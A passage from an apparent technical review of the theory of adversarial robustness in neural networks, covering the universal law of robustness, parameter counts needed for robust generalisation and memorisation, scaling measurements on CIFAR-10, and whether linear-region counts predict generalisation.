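CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 input dimensions, so nd is about 1.5×10⁸. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a model would need a Lipschitz constant L of about 55 with 50,000 parameters, 4 with 10⁷, and 1 with 1.5×10⁸. A function that equals 1 or −1 at a training input keeps its sign within a distance 1/L of that input. The largest guaranteed distance therefore grows from 0.018 to about 0.26 and then 1 across these three models, on a scale where two random inputs are about 1.4 apart.

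The constants greatly affect the bound. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version of the law with an explicit, unoptimised factor of ε/512. For Gaussian inputs, pure-noise labels and the smallest W and J the theorem allows, 10⁷ parameters then give a bound of 0.004 instead of 4. The proven bound exceeds 1 only for models with about 150 parameters or fewer. The law is therefore much more informative about how smoothness must scale with n, d and p than about the Lipschitz constant of any particular network.

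Bubeck and Sellke make estimates for two image datasets and call them highly speculative. For MNIST, they use experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 2×10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at about 3×10⁶. MNIST images vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke replace the input dimension d with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. With 60,000 images, nd is then between about 10⁶ and 10⁷. This range is closer to the measurements than the classical rule of one parameter per example, but the jump happened at fewer parameters than the range predicts.

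"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates the parameters needed for ImageNet by multiplying the number of images by their effective dimension. There are 1.4×10⁷ images of about 2×10⁵ numbers each, and the paper assumes an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than that. This gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robustly trained networks of the time. The paper suggests that robust ImageNet models may not exist simply because nobody has trained a large enough network. The prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, however. The paper also cites an estimate of about 40, which would give 5.6×10⁸ parameters, within the range of those existing networks. It warns that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, since data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

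### Smooth fits that do not generalise

The rate √(nd/p) is close to the best possible. On a high-dimensional sphere, random inputs are almost always at least 1 apart, so one can place a bump of radius 1 on each training input and give it the height of that input's label:

f(x) = Σ yᵢ·b(‖x − xᵢ‖), with b(0) = 1 and b(a) = 0 for a ≥ 1

This function fits every label with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Its n(d+1) parameters are the coordinates and labels of the training examples. With a smaller number of parameters p, one can first project the inputs onto a subspace of dimension p/n. For n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and p = 10⁷, the subspace has 200 dimensions. The projected inputs are closer together, so the Lipschitz constant rises to about √(3,072/200), or 3.9.

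The bump function also outputs 0 at almost every new input, because those inputs are at least 1 away from all the training inputs too. A large, smooth model can therefore fit the training data perfectly without learning anything that applies to new inputs. Li and colleagues prove that robust accuracy on unseen data can require a model whose size is exponential in d.

Bubeck and Sellke's argument does give a generalisation bound. For a bounded loss that changes no faster than the output, and up to constants and logarithms, the generalisation gap of every function in the class with Lipschitz constant at most L is at most the larger of 1/√n and

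L·√(p/(nd))

With L = 1 and 10⁷ parameters, this term is about 0.26 for data of CIFAR-10's size. Without isoperimetry, the corresponding term would be √(p/n), or about 14. This generalisation bound combines potential expressivity with smoothness, although it measures smoothness by the global Lipschitz constant and not by local linearity. A larger p makes the bound worse unless L falls enough to compensate. For the bump function, p is about nd and the bound is about 1, which is consistent with the function's failure on new data.

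### Steepness and distance to the decision boundary

The law applies only to a function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy data with an exponentially small average squared gradient, so no such law holds for average sensitivity.

However, low average sensitivity does not make a classifier robust. With Gaussian inputs in 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one input in 10²⁸ has a first coordinate above 0.2, but nearly every input is within 0.25 of that region. A classifier that changes its output only in that region is constant on almost all inputs, but an attacker can fool it by moving almost any input by 0.25.

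von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, this distance does not depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. They consider a finite class of classifiers, take p to be the logarithm of its size, and assume isoperimetry and p ≥ n. Under some regularity conditions, any classifier whose training error is clearly below the lowest expected error in the class has an average distance to the boundary of at most about √(p/(nd)), as long as this exceeds a floor of order 1/√d. For data of CIFAR-10's size and p = 10⁷, this is again about 0.26.

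Their theorem for infinite classes uses a related measure based on the scores. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both measures and test accuracy increased with network width.

### Unbounded weights and the number of kinks

The law requires a limit on the size of the parameters, because a single real number of unlimited size can index a list of functions, so a one-parameter model could approximate every smooth function. Bubeck and Sellke also construct a three-layer network that violates the law with one adjustable weight and a specially designed activation function. For ordinary networks with D layers and bounded weights, they obtain a lower bound of √(nd/(Dp)) on the Lipschitz constant, and the factor D nearly disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate. A bound also holds for pruned networks. If only s of the p weights are non-zero, it depends on s and the logarithm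 of p.

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture for one hidden layer, up to a logarithmic factor, without limiting the weights. The proof covers ReLU and every other continuous piecewise linear activation, for inputs uniform on a sphere or Gaussian. Each neuron puts a kink in the function along a hyperplane, and kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. At a kink, the slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L. In the tent function, for example, L is 1 and the slope changes by 1, −2 and 1. A smooth function therefore has an equivalent description with bounded coefficients, even if the network's weights are enormous. Shmalo builds the finite net from these descriptions.

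This approach also gives a bound in terms of realised expressivity. Let k be the number of distinct hyperplanes on which the trained function has a kink, with k ≤ n. Then, up to a logarithm,

Lip(f) ≥ constant · ε·√(n/(k+1))

however many neurons the network has. In a network with one hidden layer, these hyperplanes are the boundaries between linear regions, so a function that fits noise with few boundaries must be steep somewhere. The bound on ε at the end of the previous section decreased with the density of boundaries, but only for fixed limits on the slope and on its change at each boundary. Shmalo's theorem shows that a network fitting noise may be unable to keep those limits when it has few boundaries.

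### Inputs without isoperimetry

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) assumes only that the inputs lie in a bounded region, and obtains a lower bound of about √(n/p) on the Lipschitz constant. The factor d disappears because a smooth function can vary much more across the inputs when isoperimetry doesn't hold. For example, if the inputs are spread along a single line, a function with Lipschitz constant L can vary by about L instead of L/√d.

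Wu and colleagues conclude that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit, and note that models with 10⁶ parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10. A weaker lower bound is consistent with this but does not establish it. For n = 50,000 and p = 10⁷, √(n/p) is small, at 0.07. More generally, as Peter notes, Wu and colleagues show that fitting below the noise level takes at least about nε² parameters, so ε√(n/p) is at most about 1 for any model that large.

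The second bound, n^(1/d), applies to models of any size. If n inputs lie in a bounded region of d dimensions, some of them must be within about n^(−1/d) of each other, and noise can give these neighbours different labels. More data reduces this distance, which makes a smooth fit harder. For 50,000 inputs, the bound is only 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions and about 2 in 15 dimensions.

Peter still assumes concentration, but in a weaker form, and extends the law to mixtures of unequal distributions, models with several outputs, and inputs that depend on one another in sequence. The rate √(nd/p) holds in each case, with some changes to the constants and the required sample size.

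### The link to robust generalisation

The law concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, and Bubeck and Sellke left its relation to robust test error as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up for squared loss. Let R be the ordinary training error, and suppose an attacker can move an input by up to ρ. The output then changes by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most (√R + Lρ)². The expected error on new data is at least σ², with or without an attack. Subtracting gives

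robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.1, a perfect fit and Lρ = 0.1, the robust gap is at least 0.09. The ordinary gap is at least σ² − R, which is 0.1 here, and the lower bound on the robust gap can never exceed σ² − R. The inequality therefore shows that fitting noise smoothly leaves a robust gap, but it does not explain why the robust gap on CIFAR-10 is so much larger than the ordinary one.

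More and colleagues then derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. For all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they recover the n^(1/d) rate. For only those functions with a small robust loss, they obtain a bound that depends on ρ. When the fit is perfect, this bound levels off near σ/ρ as n grows. Wu and colleagues' bound covers the same functions but keeps growing with n, so the dependence on ρ seems to come from the method of proof. More and colleagues leave experiments to future work, and neither of their bounds depends directly on the number of parameters.

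### Measured robustness and model size

The most detailed measurements come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on attacked CIFAR-10-like images, using between 5 and 100 million synthetic images, and let each pixel change by up to 8 steps out of 255. For synthetic images as good as real ones, they modelled the test loss as

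loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and E a part that no amount of scaling removes. With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computation was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

The best network from Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack after training on 500 million samples. The previous record on the same kind of architecture was 70.69%, from a network with 267 million parameters. With the same training computation as that network, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% using 79 million parameters and more data. For the original 50,000 images, nd is about 154 million, so the 79-million-parameter network is below that threshold, yet it is more robust than the 267-million-parameter network, which is above it. Because the constants are missing, we shouldn't expect a sharp change at 154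 million, but a network of that size is clearly not automatically robust.

The benefit of more data need not contradict the law, even though √(nd/p) grows with n. The law applies only to models that fit the data below the noise level, and the networks in the runs behind the scaling formula generally saw each synthetic image only once, which gave them little chance to memorise noise. Bubeck and Sellke mention stopping training at the noise level as a way to avoid the law's conclusion.

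Bartoldson and colleagues' formula also predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best network. Part of the remaining error arises because some attacked images no longer clearly show the labelled object, and adding parameters would not remove this error. The team judged this to be true of 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, after three team members and GPT-4 examined them. Average human accuracy was also about 90%, assuming that people would get all the other images right.

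*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a steadier effect of size. Across many image models, the success rate of attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, from nearly 50% for ResNet50 to below 15% for DINOv2-G. But this average covers random perturbations, masks, pasted objects and two sets of altered images. It leaves out gradient attacks such as PGD, so it may be a poor guide to adversarial accuracy. The models were also trained differently, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) summarises earlier work on images in similar terms to Bartoldson and colleagues: data, depth and width all help, but scale alone is not a full solution.

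### Whether training finds the smooth function

The law gives the number of parameters necessary for a smooth fit. The bump function shows that a smooth fit with about nd parameters exists, but that fit is constructed directly from the training data, and the proof doesn't imply that gradient descent on a network would find anything similar. Bubeck and Sellke think that a version of the law without label noise might hold, but that it would have to account for the dynamics of training.

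Peter describes a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues that differs by type of model. Random-feature models, which train only their last layer, were not robust at any size by the paper's measure of sensitivity. But certain networks linearised around their starting weights reached the smoothness that the law permits once p was at least about nd.

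## The network size needed for robustness on unseen data

Bubeck and Sellke's law covers only the training set, and their bump function shows that a smooth fit can fail on new inputs. Li and colleagues ask how many parameters, their measure of potential expressivity, a network needs for low robust test error. About nd parameters are enough for robustness on n training points in d dimensions. But they prove that some data require a number of parameters exponential in d for robustness on new inputs. They derive their lower bounds using the VC dimension.

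### Separated classes

No classifier can be robust if an attacker can turn an input of one class into an input of another. Li and colleagues therefore assume that inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart and that the attacker moves an input by at most δ. They take δ to be smaller than r, so the ratio ρ = δ/r lies between 0 and 1. Their results hold whether distance is Euclidean or the largest difference in any one coordinate.

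Standard image datasets have this property, at least in the images people have collected. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures the largest pixel difference between images with different labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, while the usual attack moves each pixel by 0.031. This makes ρ about 0.29. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, has the smallest separation of the four datasets checked, at 0.094 against the same attack size, after three faulty examples are removed.

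Separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists. For two classes A and B, let a be the distance from x to the nearest point of A, and b the distance to the nearest point of B. Li and colleagues use

f*(x) = (b − a) / (b + a)

which is 1 on A and −1 on B. The sum a + b is never less than 2r, and neither distance changes faster than x moves, so the Lipschitz constant of f* is at most 1/r. If an attacker moves a member of A by δ, then a is at most δ and f* is at least 1 − ρ. This is still positive, so the answer stays correct. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of classes.

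However, the formula requires the full sets A and B, and a network might need a great many parameters to compute it. Li and colleagues' bounds on the number of parameters are below, where O(d) is a quantity that grows at most in proportion to d and Ω(d) is one that grows at least in proportion to d.

| Goal | Parameters that are enough | Parameters needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Zero robust training error on n points | about nd | order √(nd) |
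| Low robust test error, separated classes | exp(O(d)) | exp(Ω(d)) |
| Low robust test error, classes also linearly separable | exp(O(d)) | exp(Ω(d)) |
| Low robust test error, data on a k-dimensional manifold | exp(O(k)), up to logarithms of d in the exponent | exp(Ω(k)) |

Two classes are linearly separable if a hyperplane has one class on each side. A k-dimensional manifold is a curved surface on which one can move in k independent directions.

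The upper bound on network size for separated classes comes from approximating f*. At any attacked input, f* is at least 1 − ρ away from zero, so a network that stays within 1 − ρ of f* has the right sign at all of these inputs. Such a network can approximate f* separately on each small cell of the input space, and the number of cells is exponential in d.

Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, which shows that separated classes can require exponentially many parameters even for ordinary classification, without attacks. Real networks classify images well with far fewer parameters, so separation alone is too weak an assumption to describe image data. Li and colleagues therefore go on to study linearly separable classes, where ordinary classification is easy.

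### Robust memorisation

A network robustly memorises a training set if it gives every point within δ of a training input that input's label. Li and colleagues build such a network from one small sub-network per positive training point. The sub-network computes the approximate squared distance to its point, then converts this into a value ψ. The value is above 3/4 within distance δ of the point, and below 1/(2n) everywhere an attacker can get to from a negative example. The full network outputs

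4·Σψᵢ − 5/2

Near a positive example this is at least 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and near a negative one it is at most 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. Computing a squared distance in d dimensions takes about d parameters, so the whole network needs about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires ρ to be below 1/2. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 1.5×10⁸, which is also the threshold in the law of robustness.

The lower bound of √(nd) would be only about 12,400 parameters for CIFAR-10. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) examines how the number of parameters needed depends on ρ, using Euclidean distance. It proves the √(nd) bound for ρ of at least √(1 − 1/d), which is above 0.9998 in 3,072 dimensions. If ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), about √n parameters are enough, plus d for the input connections. Up to logarithmic factors, this is no more than memorisation without robustness requires. But for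 data of CIFAR-10's size, this result applies only to ρ below 10⁻⁷, which is far too small to be useful.

For ratios in between, the paper's strongest new bound is on the width of the first layer. The short proof uses d images that each have one white pixel on a black background, all labelled "yes", and one completely black image labelled "no". The black image is at distance 1 from each of the others, so r is 1/2 and the attacker can move any image by ρ/2. The first layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with m rows, one per neuron. If W maps two inputs to the same result, the network gives both the same output.

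Robustness therefore requires every vector that W sends to zero to be more than ρ from every one-pixel image. The vectors that W sends to zero form a subspace of dimension at least d − m. The squared distances from the d one-pixel images to this subspace add up to at most m, so at least one image is within √(m/d) of it. So ρ is at most √(m/d), which means that m is at least ρ²d.

With d = 3,072 and ρ = 1/2, the first layer needs at least 768 neurons and so about 2.4 million weights, roughly 190 times the √(nd) figure. Kim and colleagues also show that about nd²ρ⁴ parameters are enough for ρ above 1/(5√d). For n = 50,000 and ρ = 1/2, this is 3×10¹⁰, four orders of magnitude more than the 2.4 million minimum. It is also larger than Li and colleagues' nd, but Kim and colleagues count every entry of the weight matrices, while Li and colleagues count only the non-zero weights of a very wide network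 whose weights are mostly zero.

Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, study width alone. For networks narrower than the input dimension d, the robustness radius they can guarantee shrinks like n^(−2/width), where n is the number of training points. Width proportional to log n is necessary and sufficient to keep the radius fixed as n grows. Networks of constant width can memorise any number of points, but they lose robustness as n increases. The constants are large, though, and for a network 12 neurons wide the impossibility result applies only from about 10²² training points.

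### Why new inputs can require exponentially many parameters

Li and colleagues' main proof constructs linearly separable data that no small network can classify robustly. Each of the first d − 1 coordinates takes K evenly spaced values, where K is 1/(2r) rounded down, and there is one input at each of the K^(d−1) grid positions. The labels are arbitrary. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for inputs labelled "yes" and slightly below for those labelled "no", say 0.5001 and 0.4999.

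With r = 0.1 and d = 10, K is 5 and there are 5⁹ (about two million) inputs. Any two differ by at least 0.2 in some coordinate, so the classes are separated. The hyperplane where the last coordinate equals 1/2 also divides the classes perfectly.

An attacker who can move an input by 0.0001 can set its last coordinate to exactly 1/2. Only the input's grid position then indicates its label. A robust network must classify this input correctly, so it must encode the label of every grid position. Suppose that for every assignment of labels, some network with p parameters is perfectly robust. These networks can then label the K^(d−1) midpoints in every possible way, so their VC dimension is at least K^(d−1).

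The VC dimension of a ReLU architecture with p parameters is at most about p², up to logarithms. This bound applies to one architecture at a time, while networks with p parameters can have many different layouts. Li and colleagues therefore embed all of them in a single network with about p³ parameters, whose VC dimension is at most about p⁶. Since p⁶ must be at least K^(d−1), p must be at least about

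(1/(2r))^((d−1)/6)

For r = 0.1, the required number of parameters grows fivefold with every six additional dimensions. Ignoring constants, it is only 11 in ten dimensions but about 10⁹¹ in the 784 dimensions of MNIST.

The argument so far assumes perfect robustness. If the networks may get up to 10% of the midpoints wrong, they no longer have to produce every labelling, so the definition of VC dimension does not apply directly. Li and colleagues use a counting argument instead. If there are G midpoints, then for each of the 2^G labellings some network gets at least 0.9G midpoints right, so it is right on every point of many subsets of size G/2. Averaging over all subsets of that size shows that the networks produce at least 1.6^(G/2) different labellings on at least one of them. A class with VC dimension v can produce at most (em/v)^v labellings of m points, so v must be at least 0.05G,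 which is still exponential in d.

The theorem holds for every radius below r, as long as every part of the grid has enough probability under the data distribution. Because the proof relies only on the polynomial growth of the VC dimension, it also covers networks with sigmoid activations.

### What makes the constructed data hard

Without an attacker, a classifier for these data needs only the d + 1 numbers that describe a hyperplane. Li and colleagues prove that, for any linearly separable data, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a hyperplane with test error β from about d/β² examples. These data are linearly separable because the last coordinate reveals the label. A perturbation of 0.0001 can remove that information, even though inputs with different labels are at least 0.2 apart.

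The classes are therefore far apart, but the hyperplane does not keep a wide distance from both. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers data for which some hyperplane does keep a distance r from both classes. That hyperplane is a robust classifier with d + 1 parameters, so such data does not require a large network. Finding this hyperplane takes more data than finding a merely accurate one, because the learner must see examples near the edges of the classes, and the number it needs grows with d. The exponential requirement in Li and colleagues' proof comes from the arbitrary table of labels underlying their construction.

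A network of unlimited size would also have trouble with a table of this kind. If the labels are coin flips, a training set of 50,000 examples contains the labels of at most 50,000 of the two million positions. At the other positions, the attacker removes the only clue to the label, so any classifier is wrong about half the time. More parameters would help only if the training set also covered most of the grid. On these data, it would be hard to tell whether a network failed because it had too few parameters or too few training examples.

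### Data of low dimension

Images have low effective dimension, so Li and colleagues also consider data on a k-dimensional manifold, where the required network size is exponential in k instead of d. Here they define robust error using only perturbations that stay on the manifold. Ordinary pixel attacks generally move images off the manifold because they add patterns that no natural image contains, so the upper bound does not cover them.

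For MNIST, the two bounds are too far apart to be informative. Li and colleagues cite an intrinsic dimension k of about 10. Their lower bound, (2r√(d/k))^(−k/2), exceeds one parameter only if the separation 2r is below √(k/d), which is 0.11. Yang and colleagues measured a separation of 0.737, so the lower bound is less than one parameter. The upper bound is at least 10²⁰ parameters, even without the extra logarithm in its exponent. The robust MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues trained have about three million.

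### Whether size or training is at fault

Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy is low because practical models lack expressive power, not because training algorithms are limited. Yang and colleagues argue instead that separation between classes makes robust and accurate classifiers possible, so current training methods must be at fault. Li and colleagues object that the existence of a Lipschitz classifier does not mean a network of reasonable size can compute it.

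The theorems cannot settle this, since they prove that hard distributions exist but not that images follow one. In the hard example, neighbouring grid positions have unrelated labels once the clue is gone, and nothing suggests that photographs behave this way. Robust memorisation also limits what the conjecture can mean for a benchmark. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images including the test set, so a network with about 1.8×10⁸ parameters, up to constant and logarithmic factors, could robustly memorise all of them if the test images are as far from one another as they are from the training images. Some networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' study were larger than this. Existing networks may therefore be expressive enough for perfect robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, although memorising the test set would not help on new images.

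Yang and colleagues' experiments show that the training method affects robustness even when the network's size is fixed. One of their methods, TRADES, penalises changes in the output within the attacker's range. On CIFAR-10 it reached 48.58% adversarial accuracy, with a robust generalisation gap of 42.65 percentage points. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised the accuracy to 52.32% and cut the gap to 26.49 points. Dropout leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a lack of parameters cannot explain the lower accuracy without it. But dropout slightly reduced accuracy, from 43.51% to 43.07%, with plain adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked examples. The experiments used a PGD attack with only ten steps, so all of these figures may be too high.

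Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, suggest how both explanations could be partly right. A network can behave like an ordinary, non-robust classifier except within distance δ of each training point, where an override gives the correct label. Such a network is accurate on new inputs and robust on the training set, but still open to attack on new inputs, which is the usual outcome of adversarial training. The override adds only about nd parameters, whereas full robustness can need exponentially many, as Li and Li prove for a setting that does not require linear separability. Training may end up with the override because it needs far fewer parameters.

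In CIFAR-10 experiments, making a network ten times as wide raised its robust training accuracy from 64.19% to 99.57%. The robust generalisation gap stayed large at first and narrowed only for the largest networks.

Li and Li also analyse training in a case where network size clearly does not limit robustness. Each input consists of several patches. One contains a signal that points in a fixed direction for "yes" and the opposite direction for "no", while the others contain random noise at right angles to the signal. The attacker can shrink the signal almost to nothing but cannot reverse it. They prove that a two-layer convolutional network trained adversarially learns the signal only partly, then fits the attacked training examples by memorising their noise. Its robust test error after training is at least 1/2, up to a vanishing term.

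Yet two neurons aligned with the signal would classify every attacked input correctly, because the attack doesn't change the signal's sign and the noise doesn't affect these neurons' output. Training here fails to find a robust classifier that the network could easily represent, as Yang and colleagues' view would predict. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. Li and colleagues' conjecture could still hold for images, but no lower bound for image data supports it.

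### Generalisation from the size needed to represent the data

Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, connect expressivity to ordinary generalisation in a different way. They consider networks with one hidden layer and all parameters between −1 and 1. Let W₀ be a width at which some network classifies the entire data distribution correctly, with a score of at least c in favour of the right answer. W₀ depends on the data and the activation function together. For ReLU, they prove that with probability at least 1 − η, every network of width W > W₀ that minimises the cross-entropy loss on n training examples has accuracy of at least

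1 − O( W₀/(cW) + d(W₀ + c)√(log 4d)/(c√n) + √(log(2/η)/n) )

The first term falls as the network gets wider. A wide network can contain W/W₀ copies of the small one, which multiplies its score and brings the minimum training loss close to zero. The second term falls as the training set grows and does not depend on W. The bound therefore guarantees accuracy once W and n are each large enough, even if the network has far more parameters than training examples. By contrast, a bound based on the VC dimension gets worse as W increases.

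The guarantee needs a lot of data. The fraction (W₀ + c)/c is always above 1, so for MNIST's 784 dimensions and 60,000 examples the second term is more than 9, ignoring constants. Bringing it below 1 would take at least about five million examples. Yu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the data needed. Some distributions that a network of width W₀ can represent require on the order of dW₀ examples. With fewer, at least one network that minimises the training loss generalises badly, though gradient descent might find a better one.

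They also give an example in which the activation function determines how much data is necessary. The data are d equally spaced points on a line, with alternating labels. A ReLU network needs a width of at least d/2 to represent this pattern, and a number of examples proportional to d to be sure of learning it. A single neuron with activation sin(πz) represents it exactly. For d = 1,000, any sine network of width 2 or more that minimises the loss on 31 random examples is perfectly accurate, with 99% probability. Potential expressivity in this sense depends on how well the model suits the data, which the number of parameters does not measure.

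Yu and colleagues apply the same idea to robustness. Suppose networks of a certain width can fit typical training sets with a large score, but can achieve only a small average score when the sets also include suitably perturbed copies of the examples. Networks that minimise the ordinary training loss then have limited robust accuracy, because they fit the features that are easy to represent and ignore the robust ones. Yu and colleagues use Li and colleagues' grid as one example, where the last coordinate is the easy feature. The result concerns training on unperturbed data, so it helps explain why ordinary networks are fragile but does not apply to adversarial training.

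## Counts of linear regions as a predictor of generalisation

Parameter counts and VC dimensions are the same for every network with a given architecture, so they cannot distinguish a trained network that generalises from one that does not. The number of linear regions depends on the weights, and researchers can measure it in a trained network, at least along lines and planes through the input space. It is the most direct measure of realised expressivity, but it has been a poor predictor of generalisation in experiments, where networks with fewer regions have not reliably generalised better.

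### The largest possible number

Each neuron in a single hidden layer divides the input space along one hyperplane. With m neurons and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

where C(m,j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m neurons. For 96 neurons and two inputs, this is 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) proves that arranging the same 96 neurons in three layers of 32 allows far more regions. The proof uses a network that folds the input space. In the first layer, 16 neurons fold the horizontal coordinate into 16 equal strips that all map onto the interval from 0 to 1, and the other 16 do the same for the vertical coordinate, so 256 squares of the input space map onto the same square. The second layer folds that square in the same way, which brings the number of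 squares to 65,536. The last layer cuts the folded square into 529 pieces, and these cuts reappear in each of the 65,536 squares, so the network has at least 34.7 million regions.

In general, for L layers of widths n₁ to n_L, each at least d, the maximum is at least

(⌊n₁/d⌋ · … · ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋)^d · ( C(n_L,0) + … + C(n_L,d) )

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This grows exponentially with depth. An earlier bound, which *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) restates, lacks the exponent d and gives only 135,424 regions for the same network. The simplest upper limit is 2⁹⁶, or about 8×10²⁸, because each neuron is either on or off.

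Montúfar and colleagues point out that a small enough change to the weights of such a network preserves all of its linear regions, because every region has some volume. Random weights therefore have a non-zero chance of producing at least as many regions. That chance may be extremely small. Montúfar and colleagues also suggest that the repetition created by folding might help deep networks generalise. For this to happen, trained networks would have to fold their inputs many times.

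### The typical number

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, bound the average number of regions instead of the maximum. They consider a network with N neurons, random weights and random biases. If N is at least d, the expected number of activation regions in a large enough cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

(T·N)^d / d!

The constant T depends on how large the neurons' gradients are and how tightly the biases cluster around any value. A heuristic argument puts the total number of regions over the whole input space at about N^d/d!, which is also the approximate count for a single hidden layer. With two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, this is 96²/2 = 4,608. By this estimate, the average network of this shape has about as many regions as a one-layer network with 96 neurons, and several thousand times fewer than the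 folding construction.

The gap is easiest to explain for a network with one input. A neuron adds a boundary wherever its pre-activation crosses zero, so to add many boundaries, its pre-activation must rise and fall many times around the same level. The ten-layer network of tents from the first section does this with steep slopes. Its slope doubles from one layer to the next, reaching 512, and every tent passes through the level at which the next layer switches. The usual random starting weights keep gradients at about the same size in every layer, so a typical neuron's pre-activation crosses zero only a few times per unit of length in any layer. Precisely placed biases would reduce the need for steep slopes, but random biases are not precisely placed, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that gradient descent has trouble learning either steep slopes or precise biases.

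T is not guaranteed to stay moderate during training, so they tested tasks where having many regions should help. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on MNIST with some labels randomised, and on random points in the plane with random labels. Networks that memorised more had slightly more regions, but the count always stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value. When there was too much to memorise, training failed and the number of regions did not rise sharply.

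The theorem is much weaker in high dimensions. If a network has N neurons and more than N inputs, the bound on the density of regions is 2^N, no lower than the maximum. MNIST has 784 inputs, so for a network with 192 neurons the low counts are known only along lines and planes. Still, the count depends mainly on the number of neurons, so comparing it between networks of different sizes mostly compares their sizes. It also changes little between a network that learns real labels and one that memorises random labels, although only the first can generalise.

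### Sensitivity and region crossings

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) compared region counts with sensitivity on a much larger scale. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The networks had 2 to 65 layers and up to 65,536 neurons per layer. Each used one of five activation functions and one of five training algorithms. For the main comparison they kept 2,160 networks with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 with at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100. Because these networks make almost no training errors, their generalisation gap is practically the same as their test error.

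To measure sensitivity, they computed the Jacobian of the class probabilities at each test image, took the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and averaged over the images. To measure the density of region boundaries near realistic images, they drew a closed path through horizontally shifted copies of a test image and counted how often a neuron switched on or off along it, checking about a million points on each path.

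The Jacobian norm rose with the generalisation gap on all four image datasets tested. The number of transitions between linear regions did not generally correlate with the gap, because larger networks have more neurons that can switch but often generalised better. The best network on CIFAR-10 had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training data.

Transitions were more informative when both networks had the same size. Novak and colleagues trained pairs that differed in one respect:

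- true or random labels
- with or without data augmentation, which adds shifted and flipped copies of the training images
- ReLU or a saturating activation function
- small batches of examples or the whole training set at each step

The Jacobian norm was consistently lower in the setting that generalised better. The number of transitions was also lower, except in the comparison of batch sizes. Region density therefore carries some information about generalisation, but differences in size can hide it.

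Where regions are counted also matters. In a 20-layer network trained on MNIST, both measures stayed level along random loops, but on a loop through three training images they dropped sharply near those images. A count over the whole input space would not show this difference, because images occupy a tiny part of the space.

### What the Jacobian norm measures

The success of the Jacobian norm does not show by itself that flatter functions generalise better, because the norm also depends on confidence. With two classes, let s be the score in favour of "yes" and p its probability. Then

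dp/dx = p(1 − p) · ds/dx

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. For the tent classifier at x = 0.9, the slope of the score is 1 and the slope of the probability is 0.24. Multiplying the scores by 100 raises the slope of the score to 100 but reduces the slope of the probability to about 4×10⁻¹⁶.

Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the scores predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities. Some of the latter's correlation with test performance probably comes from the network's uncertainty, since a network that is unsure about many test images is likely to get more of them wrong. The norm of the probability Jacobian was not always a reliable guide for individual images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those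 of correctly classified ones, as one would expect when a network is confidently wrong.

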